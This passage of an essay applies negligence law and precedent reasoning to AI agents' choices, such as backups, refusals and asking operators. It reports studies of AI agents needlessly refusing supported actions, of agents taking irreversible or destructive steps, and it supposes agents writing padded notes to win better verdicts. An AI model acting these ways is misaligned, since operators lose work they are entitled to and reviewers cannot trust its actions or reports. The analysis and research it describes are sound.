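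The distortions in this example are small, since choosing 0.90 instead of 1 wastes only about 1% of the net benefit. It is unclear whether they are small in practice. Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was no evidence on how often courts set the wrong standard or how people respond. The calculation shows the direction of each pull, but not which is stronger under a particular standard.

### Penalties and needless refusal

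A developer who penalises an AI agent in training faces the same problem as a lawmaker. Suppose the developer thinks half of the agent's careless acts go unpunished and doubles the penalty to compensate, as economists have often recommended for crime. Calfee and Craswell show that this works when the penalty covers only the excess harm, and in the example it brings the actor to exactly 1. But if the penalty covers all the harm and w is 0.25, doubling it moves the actor from 0.90 down to 0.77. In that case, the developer should instead cut the penalty by a third.

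Many decisions are between two options, such as making a backup or skipping it. Schwartz explains that in such cases, errors in either direction weaken the incentive to comply, because they bring the two options' chances of punishment closer together. But an AI agent often has a third option, refusing the task.

Suppose an agent's score is measured in hours. It gains 2 for completing a migration, loses 1 for making a backup first, and loses 4 if graders condemn it. Graders condemn 60% of the agents that skip the backup and mistakenly condemn 30% of those that make one. Skipping the backup then scores −0.4 on average and making it scores −0.2, so the agent refuses the task if refusing scores 0. If graders instead condemned 90% of the agents that skipped the backup and none of those that made one, making the backup would score 1, and the agent would do the migration. Refusing looks safe to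 the agent only because nobody penalises it, but the operator still needs the database moved.

Language models sometimes hold back when they shouldn't. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 106 workplace situations, asking whether an agent should go ahead with a proposed action. The models held back 28.1% of the actions that the evidence supported but allowed only 1.0% of the unsafe ones. For example, every configuration stopped an agent from sending debt notices to 12,400 people using an unlawful method. But 24 of the 30 also stopped a single notice after the legal basis, the recipient's records and the procedure had all passed signed checks.

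The opposite error was more common when models had to do the work themselves. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Serdar and Mertayak's models only judged a written description, while Liu and colleagues' agents had an instruction to carry out. The situations that called for approval in *SteerBench-Work* may also have been harder than those that called for holding back. An operator can't conclude that a model that is cautious as a reviewer will also be cautious when it acts.

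It is also unclear whether penalties cause the refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) and Kim and Kumar's *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describe evidence that stronger safety training can lead models to refuse harmless requests. But *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers the explanation that models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that happens to appear in harmful requests. This fits the debt notice better than fear of a penalty does. The signed checks should have reassured an agent weighing its chance of condemnation, but they would not have reassured one reacting to familiar wording. If this explanation is right, changing the penalty will help less than training on harmless cases that resemble harmful ones.

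### When uncertainty is useful

Someone who can't know where the limit lies can still choose how likely they are to be within it. The legal scholar Alex Raskolnikov called this probabilistic compliance. In the example, an actor who chooses 0.90 when w is 0.25 has a 69% chance of a favourable verdict, so they aren't simply obeying or breaking the law. Baker and Raskolnikov summarise his 2017 simulations in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. The simulations suggest that greater certainty leads people to take legal positions that are more likely to succeed, and the table shows the same tendency.

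Baker and Raskolnikov argue that uncertainty hurts the people it affects if authorities mostly pursue serious violations, or if penalties rise with the size of the violation. When judges vary more widely, they are more likely to find an actor's conduct outrageous, which raises the expected penalty. They are also more likely to find it beyond reproach, but that brings no reward. By contrast, a risk-neutral actor doesn't mind uncertainty about whether anyone will inspect its conduct, or about the size of the penalty, as long as the averages stay the same. A developer that wants to keep an agent alert could therefore vary when it checks the agent's work while keeping the criteria clear.

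Some uncertainty about the criteria may still help when actors differ. *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) points out that a known limit encourages people with very different costs to do the same thing. Suppose one actor's benefit is 3.6x − x², another's is 4.4x − x², and the harm from each is x². The best levels are 0.9 for the first and 1.1 for the second, but with a known limit of 1, both choose 1. If the limit could fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, they choose about 0.94 and 1.06. Both are then closer to their best levels, without the judge having to learn anything about either of them.

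Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add that people guess what is reasonable partly from their own situation. Someone who finds a precaution easy will assume that most people do, and so will expect a stricter standard and take more care. A well-informed judge would have wanted that extra care. This inference may work badly for AI agents. An agent can read ten thousand lines of logs in seconds, but it can infer little from that about what a human judge would expect of a person.

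Uncertainty can also make a standard harder to exploit. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci cite a 2018 analysis by Ederer and colleagues, which found that incentive schemes are harder to game when people don't know how much weight each measure carries. This benefit has to outweigh the distortions that Calfee and Craswell describe, and an agent that can't tell which of several checks matters may perform all of them.

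### Finding out more and keeping steps reversible

An agent can often learn more about the facts before it acts, even though it can't choose how its judge will think. Suppose the agent thinks that rebuilding a database is equally likely to take 20 hours or 180. The average is 100, so the backup is worth making and saves 1 hour on average, after subtracting the time spent making it. If the agent could first learn the true figure, it would skip the backup for a 20-hour rebuild and make it for a 180-hour one. That would raise the average saving to 1.3 hours, so the information is worth 18 minutes. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it takes 5 minutes to get an answer, but not if it takes an hour.

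If the two possibilities were 60 hours and 140, the agent would make the backup in either case, so the answer would be useless. A question can remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting what the agent should do. This is a reason to be cautious about methods like the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), which uses information gain to reduce ambiguity about what a user wants. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should take an action without asking if it would be acceptable under every plausible reading of the user's wishes. They found that models often ask, or suggest changing the request, when such an action exists.

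An agent can also limit the harm it might do. After a migration, it could delete the old database immediately or keep it for a week, which costs as much as half an hour of work. Suppose that one migration in 100 contains an error that somebody notices within the week. Fixing it takes 2 hours if the old database still exists and 100 if it doesn't. Keeping the database saves almost an hour of repair work on average, which is more than the half hour it costs. It also protects the agent however strict the eventual judge is, because an error would do less harm.

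The order of the steps matters too. Some of Liu and colleagues' agents, asked to cancel a flight and book another, cancelled the first before noticing that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Reading the instructions first would have taken almost no effort. The models were no better at holding back when a task changed something than when it only asked for a report. Where a problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the warning had appeared in a tool's output.

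Reversible steps have drawbacks too. Keeping an old database for a week also keeps a second copy of everyone's private data, which a thief could steal. Some steps only appear reversible. An agent can restore a customer's access to an account, but it can't undo the day the customer spent without it. An agent also can't take back a message it has sent, so for some tasks the only reversible option is to do nothing.

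### Asking first

An operator can say in one sentence whether they would rather save an hour or have a backup, and the agent can't learn this by inspecting the database. If the agent asks before acting, the operator also answers before a bad outcome can influence what they say.

But the operator's attention is limited. Serdar and Mertayak cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Somebody who approves nearly all requests may stop reading them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt and 24% when they saw a fuller account of the consequences.

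Suppose that one step in 100 would cause 10 hours of damage, and asking takes 5 minutes of the operator's time. If the operator caught every unsafe step, each request would prevent 6 minutes of damage on average, so asking would be just worthwhile. If the operator missed half of them, each request would prevent only 3 minutes, and the agent would do better to ask only about steps that are riskier or harder to undo.

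An answer also settles only what the person giving it has the authority to decide. An operator can decide how to spend the company's time but can't waive the rights of customers whose records are in the database. A court that later hears the customers' claim may treat the operator's approval as further evidence of carelessness. An agent should therefore ask someone entitled to decide the question and tell them what might go wrong.

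### Advance rulings and safe harbours

An agent can sometimes seek an advance ruling, in which an authority says before the act whether a plan would comply, and one answer can cover many cases. American taxpayers can ask the tax service for a ruling, and companies can ask the securities regulator to confirm that it won't take action over a proposed transaction. Businesses seem to value this kind of certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in which three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance, though their answers didn't commit them to paying more.

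But whoever gives the ruling may prefer to be safe. Baker and Raskolnikov argue that regulators tend to approve only plans that meet the standard easily, perhaps to avoid deciding close cases or regretting a lenient ruling. Their evidence is mostly conversations with lawyers and former officials. An operator could have similar motives. On the figures used so far, skipping the backup is right whenever a rebuild would take less than 50 hours. A cautious operator might allow it only when a rebuild would take less than 10, and the agent would then needlessly back up every database that would take between 10 and 50 hours to rebuild.

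Under such a regulator, an applicant benefits from more uncertainty about the standard. A regulator that is far too strict rejects the plan just as a slightly too strict one would, while a very lenient one passes it easily. More variation in the standard therefore raises the chance of approval without making a rejection any worse.

A safe harbour is a published set of conditions that protects anyone who meets them from condemnation. *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* argues that, under a new American standard, following good clinical guidelines can protect surgeons legally and so reduce unnecessary tests. For an AI agent deleting records, a safe harbour might require it to back them up, count the records afterwards and wait a week before deleting them.

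The effect of a safe harbour depends heavily on where its limit is set. In the example with w = 0.25, a safe harbour for everyone who takes a risk of 1 or less leads the actor to choose exactly 1. If it covers only risks up to 0.85, the actor reduces its risk from 0.90 to 0.85, because certain protection is worth more to it than the lost benefit. A strict safe harbour can therefore make over-compliance worse, while one that is too generous makes everybody take too much risk.

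The conditions may also measure the wrong thing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, contrasts asking whether a car can stop within a certain distance with asking whether it has brakes. An agent could pass the second kind of test and still be dangerous. The proposal also suggests that certification could create a presumption that a developer took due care, but that American courts would still apply Hand's formula in a negligence case and would almost never treat certification as decisive.

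### Recorded reasons and defensive practice

If no ruling is available, an agent can at least record its reasons before it acts. It should include its estimate of the risk, what it checked, what it chose not to check and why, and what would have changed its decision. This takes little time and lets a reviewer compare the reasons with the facts available when the agent acted.

Records also create bad incentives. An agent that writes "3% chance of losing all customer data" can't later plead ignorance, so a provider that fears liability might prefer vaguer notes. Or the agent might learn that long, anxious notes get better verdicts, and write them regardless of what it intends to do. An inquiry then has to work out whether the recorded reasons were the real ones.

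Doctors have long faced similar pressures. Defensive medicine is treatment that protects the doctor from a lawsuit but does little or nothing for the patient. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) distinguishes a "positive" form, in which doctors provide unnecessary services, from a "negative" form, in which they avoid risky procedures. For an AI agent, the positive form would be needless checks and questions, and the negative form would be refusals.

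*Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims* describes a 2023 survey of 1,797 physicians in Egypt, in which 84.9% said they ordered unnecessary tests and 87.8% said they avoided high-risk patients. These answers don't show how often the physicians did these things or how much it cost.

The American military health system offers better evidence on cost, because active-duty patients treated at military hospitals can't sue for negligent care, while other patients can. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used base hospital closures to compare care with and without the right to sue. They found that protecting doctors from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they call this evidence suggestive.

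Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, which a hospital association funded, covers more than 100 pieces of evidence on American reforms to malpractice law. Limits on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced the number of medical services without making patients worse off, as one would expect if doctors had been over-complying. But the evidence on diagnostic tests was mixed, even though needless testing is the best-known example of defensive medicine. Fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason for needless testing, since hospitals also earn money from tests.

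Defensive habits extend to paperwork. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, more than four-fifths said worries about malpractice affected their record-keeping. This may have improved some records, since a fuller note can help the next doctor. An operator can encourage useful records by asking an agent for a few specific facts and giving no credit for length.

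## Do language models know what people would call reasonable?

An agent that can't get an answer or a ruling in advance has to predict what its judges will call reasonable. Language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about carelessness and blame, and they predict fairly well which considerations people take into account. They are worse at predicting how much each consideration counts and how widely people disagree. An agent may also know what people would call reasonable and still fail to act on it.

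Models' knowledge of legal standards improved quickly. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on fiduciary duty, the obligation of people such as financial advisers to put a client's interests first. Nay took the correct answers from American court opinions. A model from 2020 scored 27%, worse than guessing, while the latest model in January 2023 scored 78%. But these scores measure agreement with courts, and the people who judge an agent may disagree with them.

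### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, found that what people consider reasonable usually falls between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. In one experiment, 217 people considered 13 quantities that matter in law, such as how many weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial. Some participants estimated the average amount, some the ideal, and others the reasonable or legally reasonable amount. Participants put the average wait at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the legally reasonable wait at 10. The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities, compared with about four expected by chance.

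Suppose engineers typically spend 10 minutes reading error logs before a migration and would ideally spend an hour. On Tobia's account, people would call some time in between reasonable, so an agent that reads for only 10 minutes may fall short. But different people estimated the average, ideal and reasonable amounts, so Tobia's finding is a pattern in group averages and doesn't show that any individual thinks of an average and an ideal and chooses a number between them.

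In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 2,351 people in ten countries and 33 quantities. In nine countries, the reasonable amount lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the quantities. In India this was true of only 30%, no more than expected by chance. The Indian participants also put the ideal share of pupils who are bullied above the average share, so some may have misunderstood the questions.

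The amounts varied between countries. The median answer for how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home was 48 hours in Germany and 24 in the United States. Some of this variation may come from differences in translation and recruitment. Even so, an agent can't work out how much notice is reasonable just from knowing that people choose an amount between the average and the ideal.

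This way of judging also differs from the cost-benefit test in Hand's formula. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, argues that the experiments count against the idea that ordinary people intuitively weigh costs and benefits. Many law professors don't favour that approach either. In a survey of more than 600 American law professors that Tobia and colleagues describe, 84% thought judgments of reasonableness should consider what is customary, and only 40% thought they should consider what is efficient. Training can change how people judge, however. When the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger tried out an experiment on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all of them judged purely by cost and benefit.

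### Three human experiments repeated on models

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three experiments on lay judgment with language models, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Arbel treated separate sessions with a model as separate participants, which avoided two problems. Asking a model to define reasonable care would mostly test its recall of legal texts, and showing it two versions of a case side by side would let it infer which difference the experimenter cares about and adjust its answers.

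Each session started with no memory of the others, so Arbel could assign different versions of a case to different sessions, as a medical trial assigns patients to different treatments. In some sessions, the model also had to play an invented person with a particular age, income and political outlook. In the first two experiments, Arbel compared how much scores differed between versions, rather than the scores themselves, so a model's 6 out of 10 didn't have to mean the same as a person's.

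Thousands of sessions can measure one model's tendencies very precisely, but they are not equivalent to thousands of people, because any error built into the model will affect every session. The original experiments had also been published by 2021, so the models may have learned about the results in training. Arbel accepts that this could have happened to some extent.

The first experiment was Jaeger's study of negligence, in which 99 Americans judged people who had caused accidents after skipping a precaution. The cases varied in whether 10% or 90% of people would have taken the precaution, and in whether it was worth its cost. Participants said whether the person was negligent and how confident they were, which gave a score on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much each change raised that score.

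| Change to the case | People | Models playing a person | Models with no role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precaution is common, not rare | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 | 6.75 |

Like people, the models gave more weight to common practice than to cost. When the models were playing a person, only Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed this order. Arbel takes this as a sign that models have learned how ordinary people judge carelessness rather than just repeating legal texts, which teach that common practice is only evidence of what care requires. Hand made that point about common practice when he held the owner of the tugs without radios liable.

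But the models got the size of the effects wrong. When they played a person, common practice had about twice as much effect as it did on people, and cost had about four times as much. Giving the models a role brought the effect of cost closer to the human result but moved the effect of common practice further away.

The last column is probably the most relevant to AI agents, which usually work without an invented identity. Cost had about 80% as much effect as common practice on these models, compared with about 20% for Jaeger's participants. The human figure is uncertain because the effect of cost was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 99. It could plausibly be as large as 2.56 points, which is still only about half the measured effect of common practice.

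Suppose a backup is well worth the effort, but few operators would make one. An agent that relied on its own sense of negligence would expect much more blame for skipping the backup than ordinary people would assign. The agent might still be right to make the backup, but it would be wrong about how people would judge skipping it.

In the second experiment, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. The shop assistant lies about what the item is in one version and about whether it earns points in the other. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers had found that people think the lie about points matters more to the customer, yet are more inclined to say he consented to the purchase when told that lie. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern in their ratings of consent, and seven did in their ratings of importance.

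The models' answers could still lead to a different verdict. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the customer's consent at an average of 4.72 after the lie about points, while the models rated it at 2.42. Both ratings were higher than after the lie about the item, but people leaned slightly towards saying that the customer had consented and the models leaned strongly towards saying that he hadn't. Arbel suggests that safety training may have lowered the models' ratings, though the experiment can't confirm this.

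In the third experiment, a consumer was promised there would be no fee but found one in the fine print. All eight models gave their highest rating to the likelihood that a court would enforce the fee, a lower one to the likelihood that the consumer had truly consented to it, and the lowest to its fairness. People had ranked the three in the same order. Five of the eight models gave scores closer to ordinary people's than to legal professionals', but this could easily be chance.

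Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. This is a serious limitation when a verdict depends on a threshold, as it did in the mock trial about Duluth's drawbridge.

### Answers that vary too little

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 quantities, including Tobia's original 13. About half of the people said what amount they thought was reasonable, and the rest said what amount was ideal. Each model gave its estimate of the reasonable amount 20 times for each quantity, without a persona.

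The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers. Patel and colleagues found a statistically detectable difference in the overall pattern of answers for 23 of the 25 quantities, but many of these differences were moderate. When one model answer and one human answer were drawn at random, the same group's answer was higher at least 80% of the time for only four quantities.

The models disagreed with one another much less than people did. Nearly all of them said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, and at least half of their answers on the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park were exactly $50. Half of the people's answers on the permit were at least $75 away from the human median. The models' answers varied more on some questions, such as how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal.

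Patel and colleagues say the models sometimes treat a standard as if it were a rule. The models' figure of 24 hours for a landlord's notice may be a good estimate of the middle of people's judgments, since it was also the American median in Tobia and colleagues' study. But an agent also needs to know how far its judges might be from the middle. An agent that expects every judge to set the same limit may go right up to that limit, and stricter judges will then condemn the agent.

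Asking several models wouldn't necessarily help, because they might all give the same number. It might be better to ask a model what share of people would accept each amount. Patel and colleagues asked only for the model's own figure, so their results don't show how well it would estimate these shares.

Where the models and people differed, the models often favoured the government or companies. The table gives median answers.

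| Quantity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

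The models may have been repeating a legal rule that most people don't know rather than showing a political bias. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. That rule wouldn't explain the result for the carmaker's spending on safety. Patel and colleagues didn't design their questions to detect favouritism, and they call for more targeted ones.

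The models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, older people and more educated people than to those of other participants. Patel and colleagues scored how similar each group's profile of 25 answers was to the models' profiles, where 1 means that two profiles have the same shape. The average score was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women. The largest gap was between people with a bachelor's degree (0.706) and those without one (0.687).

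These gaps are small. Patel and colleagues tested them on thousands of random combinations of the same answers, which can make even a tiny gap statistically significant. The groups of people also differed clearly on only three of the 25 quantities, so there was little disagreement on which a model could match one group better than another. A consistent lean toward one group's answers could still matter on questions where groups disagree more, such as whether a police stop was reasonable. All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

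### Knowing a standard and applying it

A model can have learned a standard and still fail to apply it at the right time. In an informal test in 2026, four models advised users on five everyday plans, such as throwing plastic bags of broken glass into the dumpster behind an apartment building or nailing new shingles over a friend's leaking roof. In one version, the user asked what the model thought of the plan. In the other, the user wanted to be guided only by the law of negligence and to drop the plan if it would break that law. Each model answered each version of each plan 100 times, and the answers were scored from 1 (advised against the plan) to 5 (approved it).

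Mentioning negligence made the advice stricter by 0.58 points on average. The largest change was in the broken glass case. When the user didn't mention negligence, Claude Opus 4.6 generally approved of the plan, with an average score of 4. When the user did, the model considered the danger to garbage collectors, and its average fell to 1. It evidently had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it by default.

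Stricter advice isn't always better, though. The test's author also gave each plan the score that negligence law seemed to support. The models' average scores were 0.63 points away from the author's when the user didn't mention negligence and 0.57 when the user did, so the extra strictness barely improved the scores overall. Claude Opus 4.6 moved much closer to the author's scores. GPT-5.2 matched all five when negligence wasn't mentioned but moved away when it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice turned firmly against a high-school player throwing a football to a young fan in the stands, which the author considered mostly acceptable.

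The test has other weaknesses. It covered only five plans, and one person wrote them and decided what the law supported. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, scored most of the answers using examples that the author had graded. A user who asks to avoid negligence is also asking for caution, so the models may have been responding to that request rather than applying the law. The models were also advising someone else, which doesn't show what they would do as agents.

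*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures the difference between judgment and action more directly. A model first judges, as an outside observer, what would be right in a situation. It then faces a matching situation as the agent, and the researchers log what it does. They compare the judgment and the action in each scenario because totals can hide disagreements. Suppose a model judges that 80 of 100 migrations need a backup and then makes 80 backups, but 15 of them are for migrations it had judged didn't need one. It has then also skipped 15 backups it had judged necessary, so its actions contradict its judgments in 30 cases even though the totals match.

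This method compares a model with itself, so a model with poor judgment could do well by acting on it consistently. To learn whether people would call an agent's level of care reasonable, researchers would also have to compare its judgments with people's.

*Principled Under Pressure* attributes the gap largely to post-training, the training after a model's initial training on text. It cites evidence that models acquire a broad understanding of morality during the initial training, but that their decisions to refuse depend on a narrow part of it concerned with harm. If so, a model may readily refuse to help with a weapon but skip a backup without hesitation, because skipping one doesn't resemble the harmful requests it learned to refuse.

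*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply when they act autonomously. In simulated companies, models that did well on tests of moral judgment sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or they came under social pressure. The reviewers in *SteerBench-Work* were more cautious than the agents in *AgentAbstain*, which fits this pattern, though the two tests used different tasks.

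Telling an agent to take reasonable care may therefore remind it of the standard without ensuring that the agent acts on it. A developer could test this by giving agents the same task with and without the instruction and comparing what they do, including how often they stop unnecessarily.

A gap between a model's judgments and its actions can reflect a different principle rather than a failure to apply a standard. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models judged how responsible patients were for harmful behaviour but gave those judgments little weight when allocating healthcare. More reasoning widened the gap. The models rated it unfair to allocate care according to past behaviour, and they seem to have followed that principle instead. Similarly, an agent might conclude that one customer caused an outage by ignoring instructions, yet still restore everyone's data in the usual order.

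## How can past cases guide a new decision?

Language models predict fairly well which facts people consider when they judge carelessness, but not how much each fact counts. Past verdicts can provide some of this information, because they show which facts prevailed when the facts supported different verdicts. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, a court must normally either follow a binding earlier ruling or distinguish it by identifying a difference that justifies another result. As Kolt and colleagues note, the law becomes more complete as such rulings accumulate.

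Suppose an AI agent has deleted a folder. The user had authorised a cleanup, and a program could regenerate the files, but no backup existed. A reviewer found the deletion reasonable. Another agent must now decide whether to delete a similar folder.

### Breaking cases into factors

Researchers began to formalise reasoning from precedent in the 1980s. Kevin Ashley's program HYPO constructed arguments about trade secrets by comparing past cases. In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven's CATO taught law students to argue in the same way. CATO describes each case as a set of factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side but can be outweighed, and CATO has 13 for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021).

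Factors need precise definitions. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which looks for signals of these factors inside language models, distinguishes the factor that someone could discover a secret by taking the product apart from the factor that the defendant did so. Similarly, the fact that a program could regenerate an agent's files is different from the fact that the agent checked that the program worked.

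The absence of a factor doesn't normally count in favour of the other side. Where it should, CATO uses a second factor. For example, one factor strengthens a company's claim if it protected its secret, and another favours the defendant if the company took no precautions.

The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) illustrates HYPO's three-step arguments with a lawsuit in which Tony Mason, an Alabama restaurant owner, accused the Jack Daniel distillery of using his secret cocktail recipe. The distillery can cite *Yokana*, which the defendant won partly because others could have worked out the secret. Mason can reply that the company in *Yokana* had told outsiders its secret, and can cite *American Precision*, where the owner won even though the secret was easy to work out. The distillery can then distinguish *American Precision*, because Mason had disclosed his recipe in negotiations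 and the owner in that case had not.

CATO can also play down a distinction. Its factors form a hierarchy, so it can generate the argument that a missing factor doesn't matter because another one serves the same purpose. Suppose the second agent's user never mentioned a cleanup but gave the agent full control of the folder. Mentioning a cleanup and giving full control both bear on whether the agent had permission, so CATO could use the full control to argue that the missing mention doesn't matter.

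### When an earlier ruling binds

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides, but they don't determine when an earlier case requires a particular decision. The philosopher John Horty proposed an answer called the reason model, which Mullins (2026) sets out in detail in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. In this model, a case consists of its facts, its outcome and the judge's reason, which is a set of factors favouring that outcome. The ruling establishes that this reason outweighs every opposing reason present in the case. Later judges may reach any decision that doesn't contradict the rankings established so far.

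In the deletion case, the reviewer's reason was that the user had authorised a cleanup and the files were replaceable. The only fact on the other side was the lack of a backup. The ruling therefore establishes

{no backup} < {authorised, replaceable},

where "<" means "is outweighed by".

Suppose the second agent also lists the files a day in advance and nobody objects, which counts further in its favour. The only possible ground for condemning it is still the lack of a backup, which the first ruling already ranked lower. The judge must therefore find the deletion reasonable.

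Now suppose that other teams use the files too. The first case contained no such fact, so the ruling doesn't settle how much the other teams' use matters. The judge may follow the ruling or condemn the deletion because of the other teams, but may not condemn it for the missing backup alone.

| Later case | Difference from the first case | Is the judge bound? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent listed the files in advance | One more fact in the agent's favour | Yes, to find the deletion reasonable |
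| Other teams use the files | One more fact against the agent | No |
| Both of these | One more fact on each side | No |
| Nobody authorised a cleanup | One fewer fact in the agent's favour | No |

Whatever the judge decides about the shared files will guide later cases. If the judge condemns the deletion because other teams used the files, the ranking gains

{authorised, replaceable} < {shared}.

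If the judge condemns the deletion, an agent that later deletes shared files will need something more in its favour, such as having warned the other teams. If the judge excuses it, the fact that files were shared will no longer be enough to condemn an agent that deletes replaceable files in an authorised cleanup.

A court has to judge the facts as they are, but an agent can change them before it acts. If the second agent deletes only the files that aren't shared, the first ruling protects it again.

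Lawyers more often think of a precedent as a rule that later courts may narrow. A first ruling might set the rule "An agent may delete replaceable files in an authorised cleanup", and a later judge might add "unless other teams use them". On the usual account, the judge may only add conditions, and the narrowed rule must still give the original result in every earlier case that relied on the old one. Horty proved that this account and the reason model allow exactly the same decisions.

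As Mullins points out, the more facts a reason includes, the less it constrains later courts. If the reviewer had said only that the files were replaceable, the ruling would also protect an agent that deleted replaceable files when nobody had authorised a cleanup, unless acting without permission counts as a separate adverse factor.

A single ruling settles very little. Suppose five facts can count in an agent's favour and five against, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. The first ruling settles 16 of them, or 32 with the shorter reason, and half of these include no facts against the agent anyway.

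Horty also described a stricter test for when a precedent binds, the result model, which does not depend on the judge's stated reason. Under this test, a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must contain every fact that favoured that side in the old case, and no opposing fact that the old case lacked. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this as *a fortiori* reasoning: what holds for a weaker case holds all the more for a stronger one.

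Judges sometimes escape a precedent by reinterpreting it. If the reviewer had mentioned only that the files were replaceable, a later judge could say that the ruling had also depended on the authorised cleanup. Mullins shows that if judges can always do this, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, and stated reasons no longer constrain anyone. Mullins therefore recommends treating such reinterpretation as a limited kind of overruling. An operator who wants agents to rely on reviewers' reasons should decide who may narrow them.

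### Collecting judgments on invented cases

Few rulings on the conduct of AI agents exist, so developers may have to create their own precedents. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to do this in four steps, using requests for legal advice as their example:

1. Researchers collect a small set of real or realistic cases. Feng and colleagues started with 33, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
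2. Experts discuss what kind of answer would be appropriate, from a refusal to detailed advice, and which facts affect their choice. Twenty legal experts took part in six workshops. For the game company, they wanted to know whether children played the games and whether advertisers also collected data.
3. A language model writes variations of each case that differ in one of these facts. In GPT-4's versions, the advertisers collected no data, collected it separately, or shared it with the company.
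4. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of answer would be. They also correct details in the invented cases that make no sense.

Varying one fact at a time can show which facts change people's judgments. In the deletion example, a developer could vary only the number of teams using the files and see when people stop calling the deletion reasonable. Because the deletion is hypothetical, no outcome can bias their answers. Developers can also use the same collection of cases with different models, because it is separate from any model's training.

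Feng and colleagues described a procedure and gave some early examples, but they didn't test whether a model with such a collection of cases behaves better. Their cases also concern answers to questions, while an agent's task can involve dozens of steps. A short description of that task might leave out the step that matters.

### Letting precedents decide

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a method they had first described in 2023 for deciding new cases from past ones. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or as not applicable. The new case gets the most common decision among the precedents. If there is a tie, it gets the decision from the most similar precedent.

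Chen and Zhang compared this with the usual approach of giving people or models written guidelines. Ninety-five people and GPT-4 Turbo did two tasks. In one, they decided whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. In the other, they predicted how members of one of two groups would rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group had seen toxic posts but had never been the target of one, and the other had both seen them and been a target. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done or the group's average rating.

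| Community or group | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had also been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Precedents helped the human participants mainly because they were binding. Participants also gave their own decisions after reading the past cases, without having to follow them. In four of the five groups, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than those made with guidelines. People seem to have been better at recognising a relevant case than at working out what followed from it. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a forum about personal conflicts, where participants' own decisions were 20 points more accurate than those made with guidelines. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's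 results differed because it tolerates ambiguous comments more. They didn't test non-binding precedents with GPT-4 Turbo, because the full set of cases wouldn't fit in its prompt.

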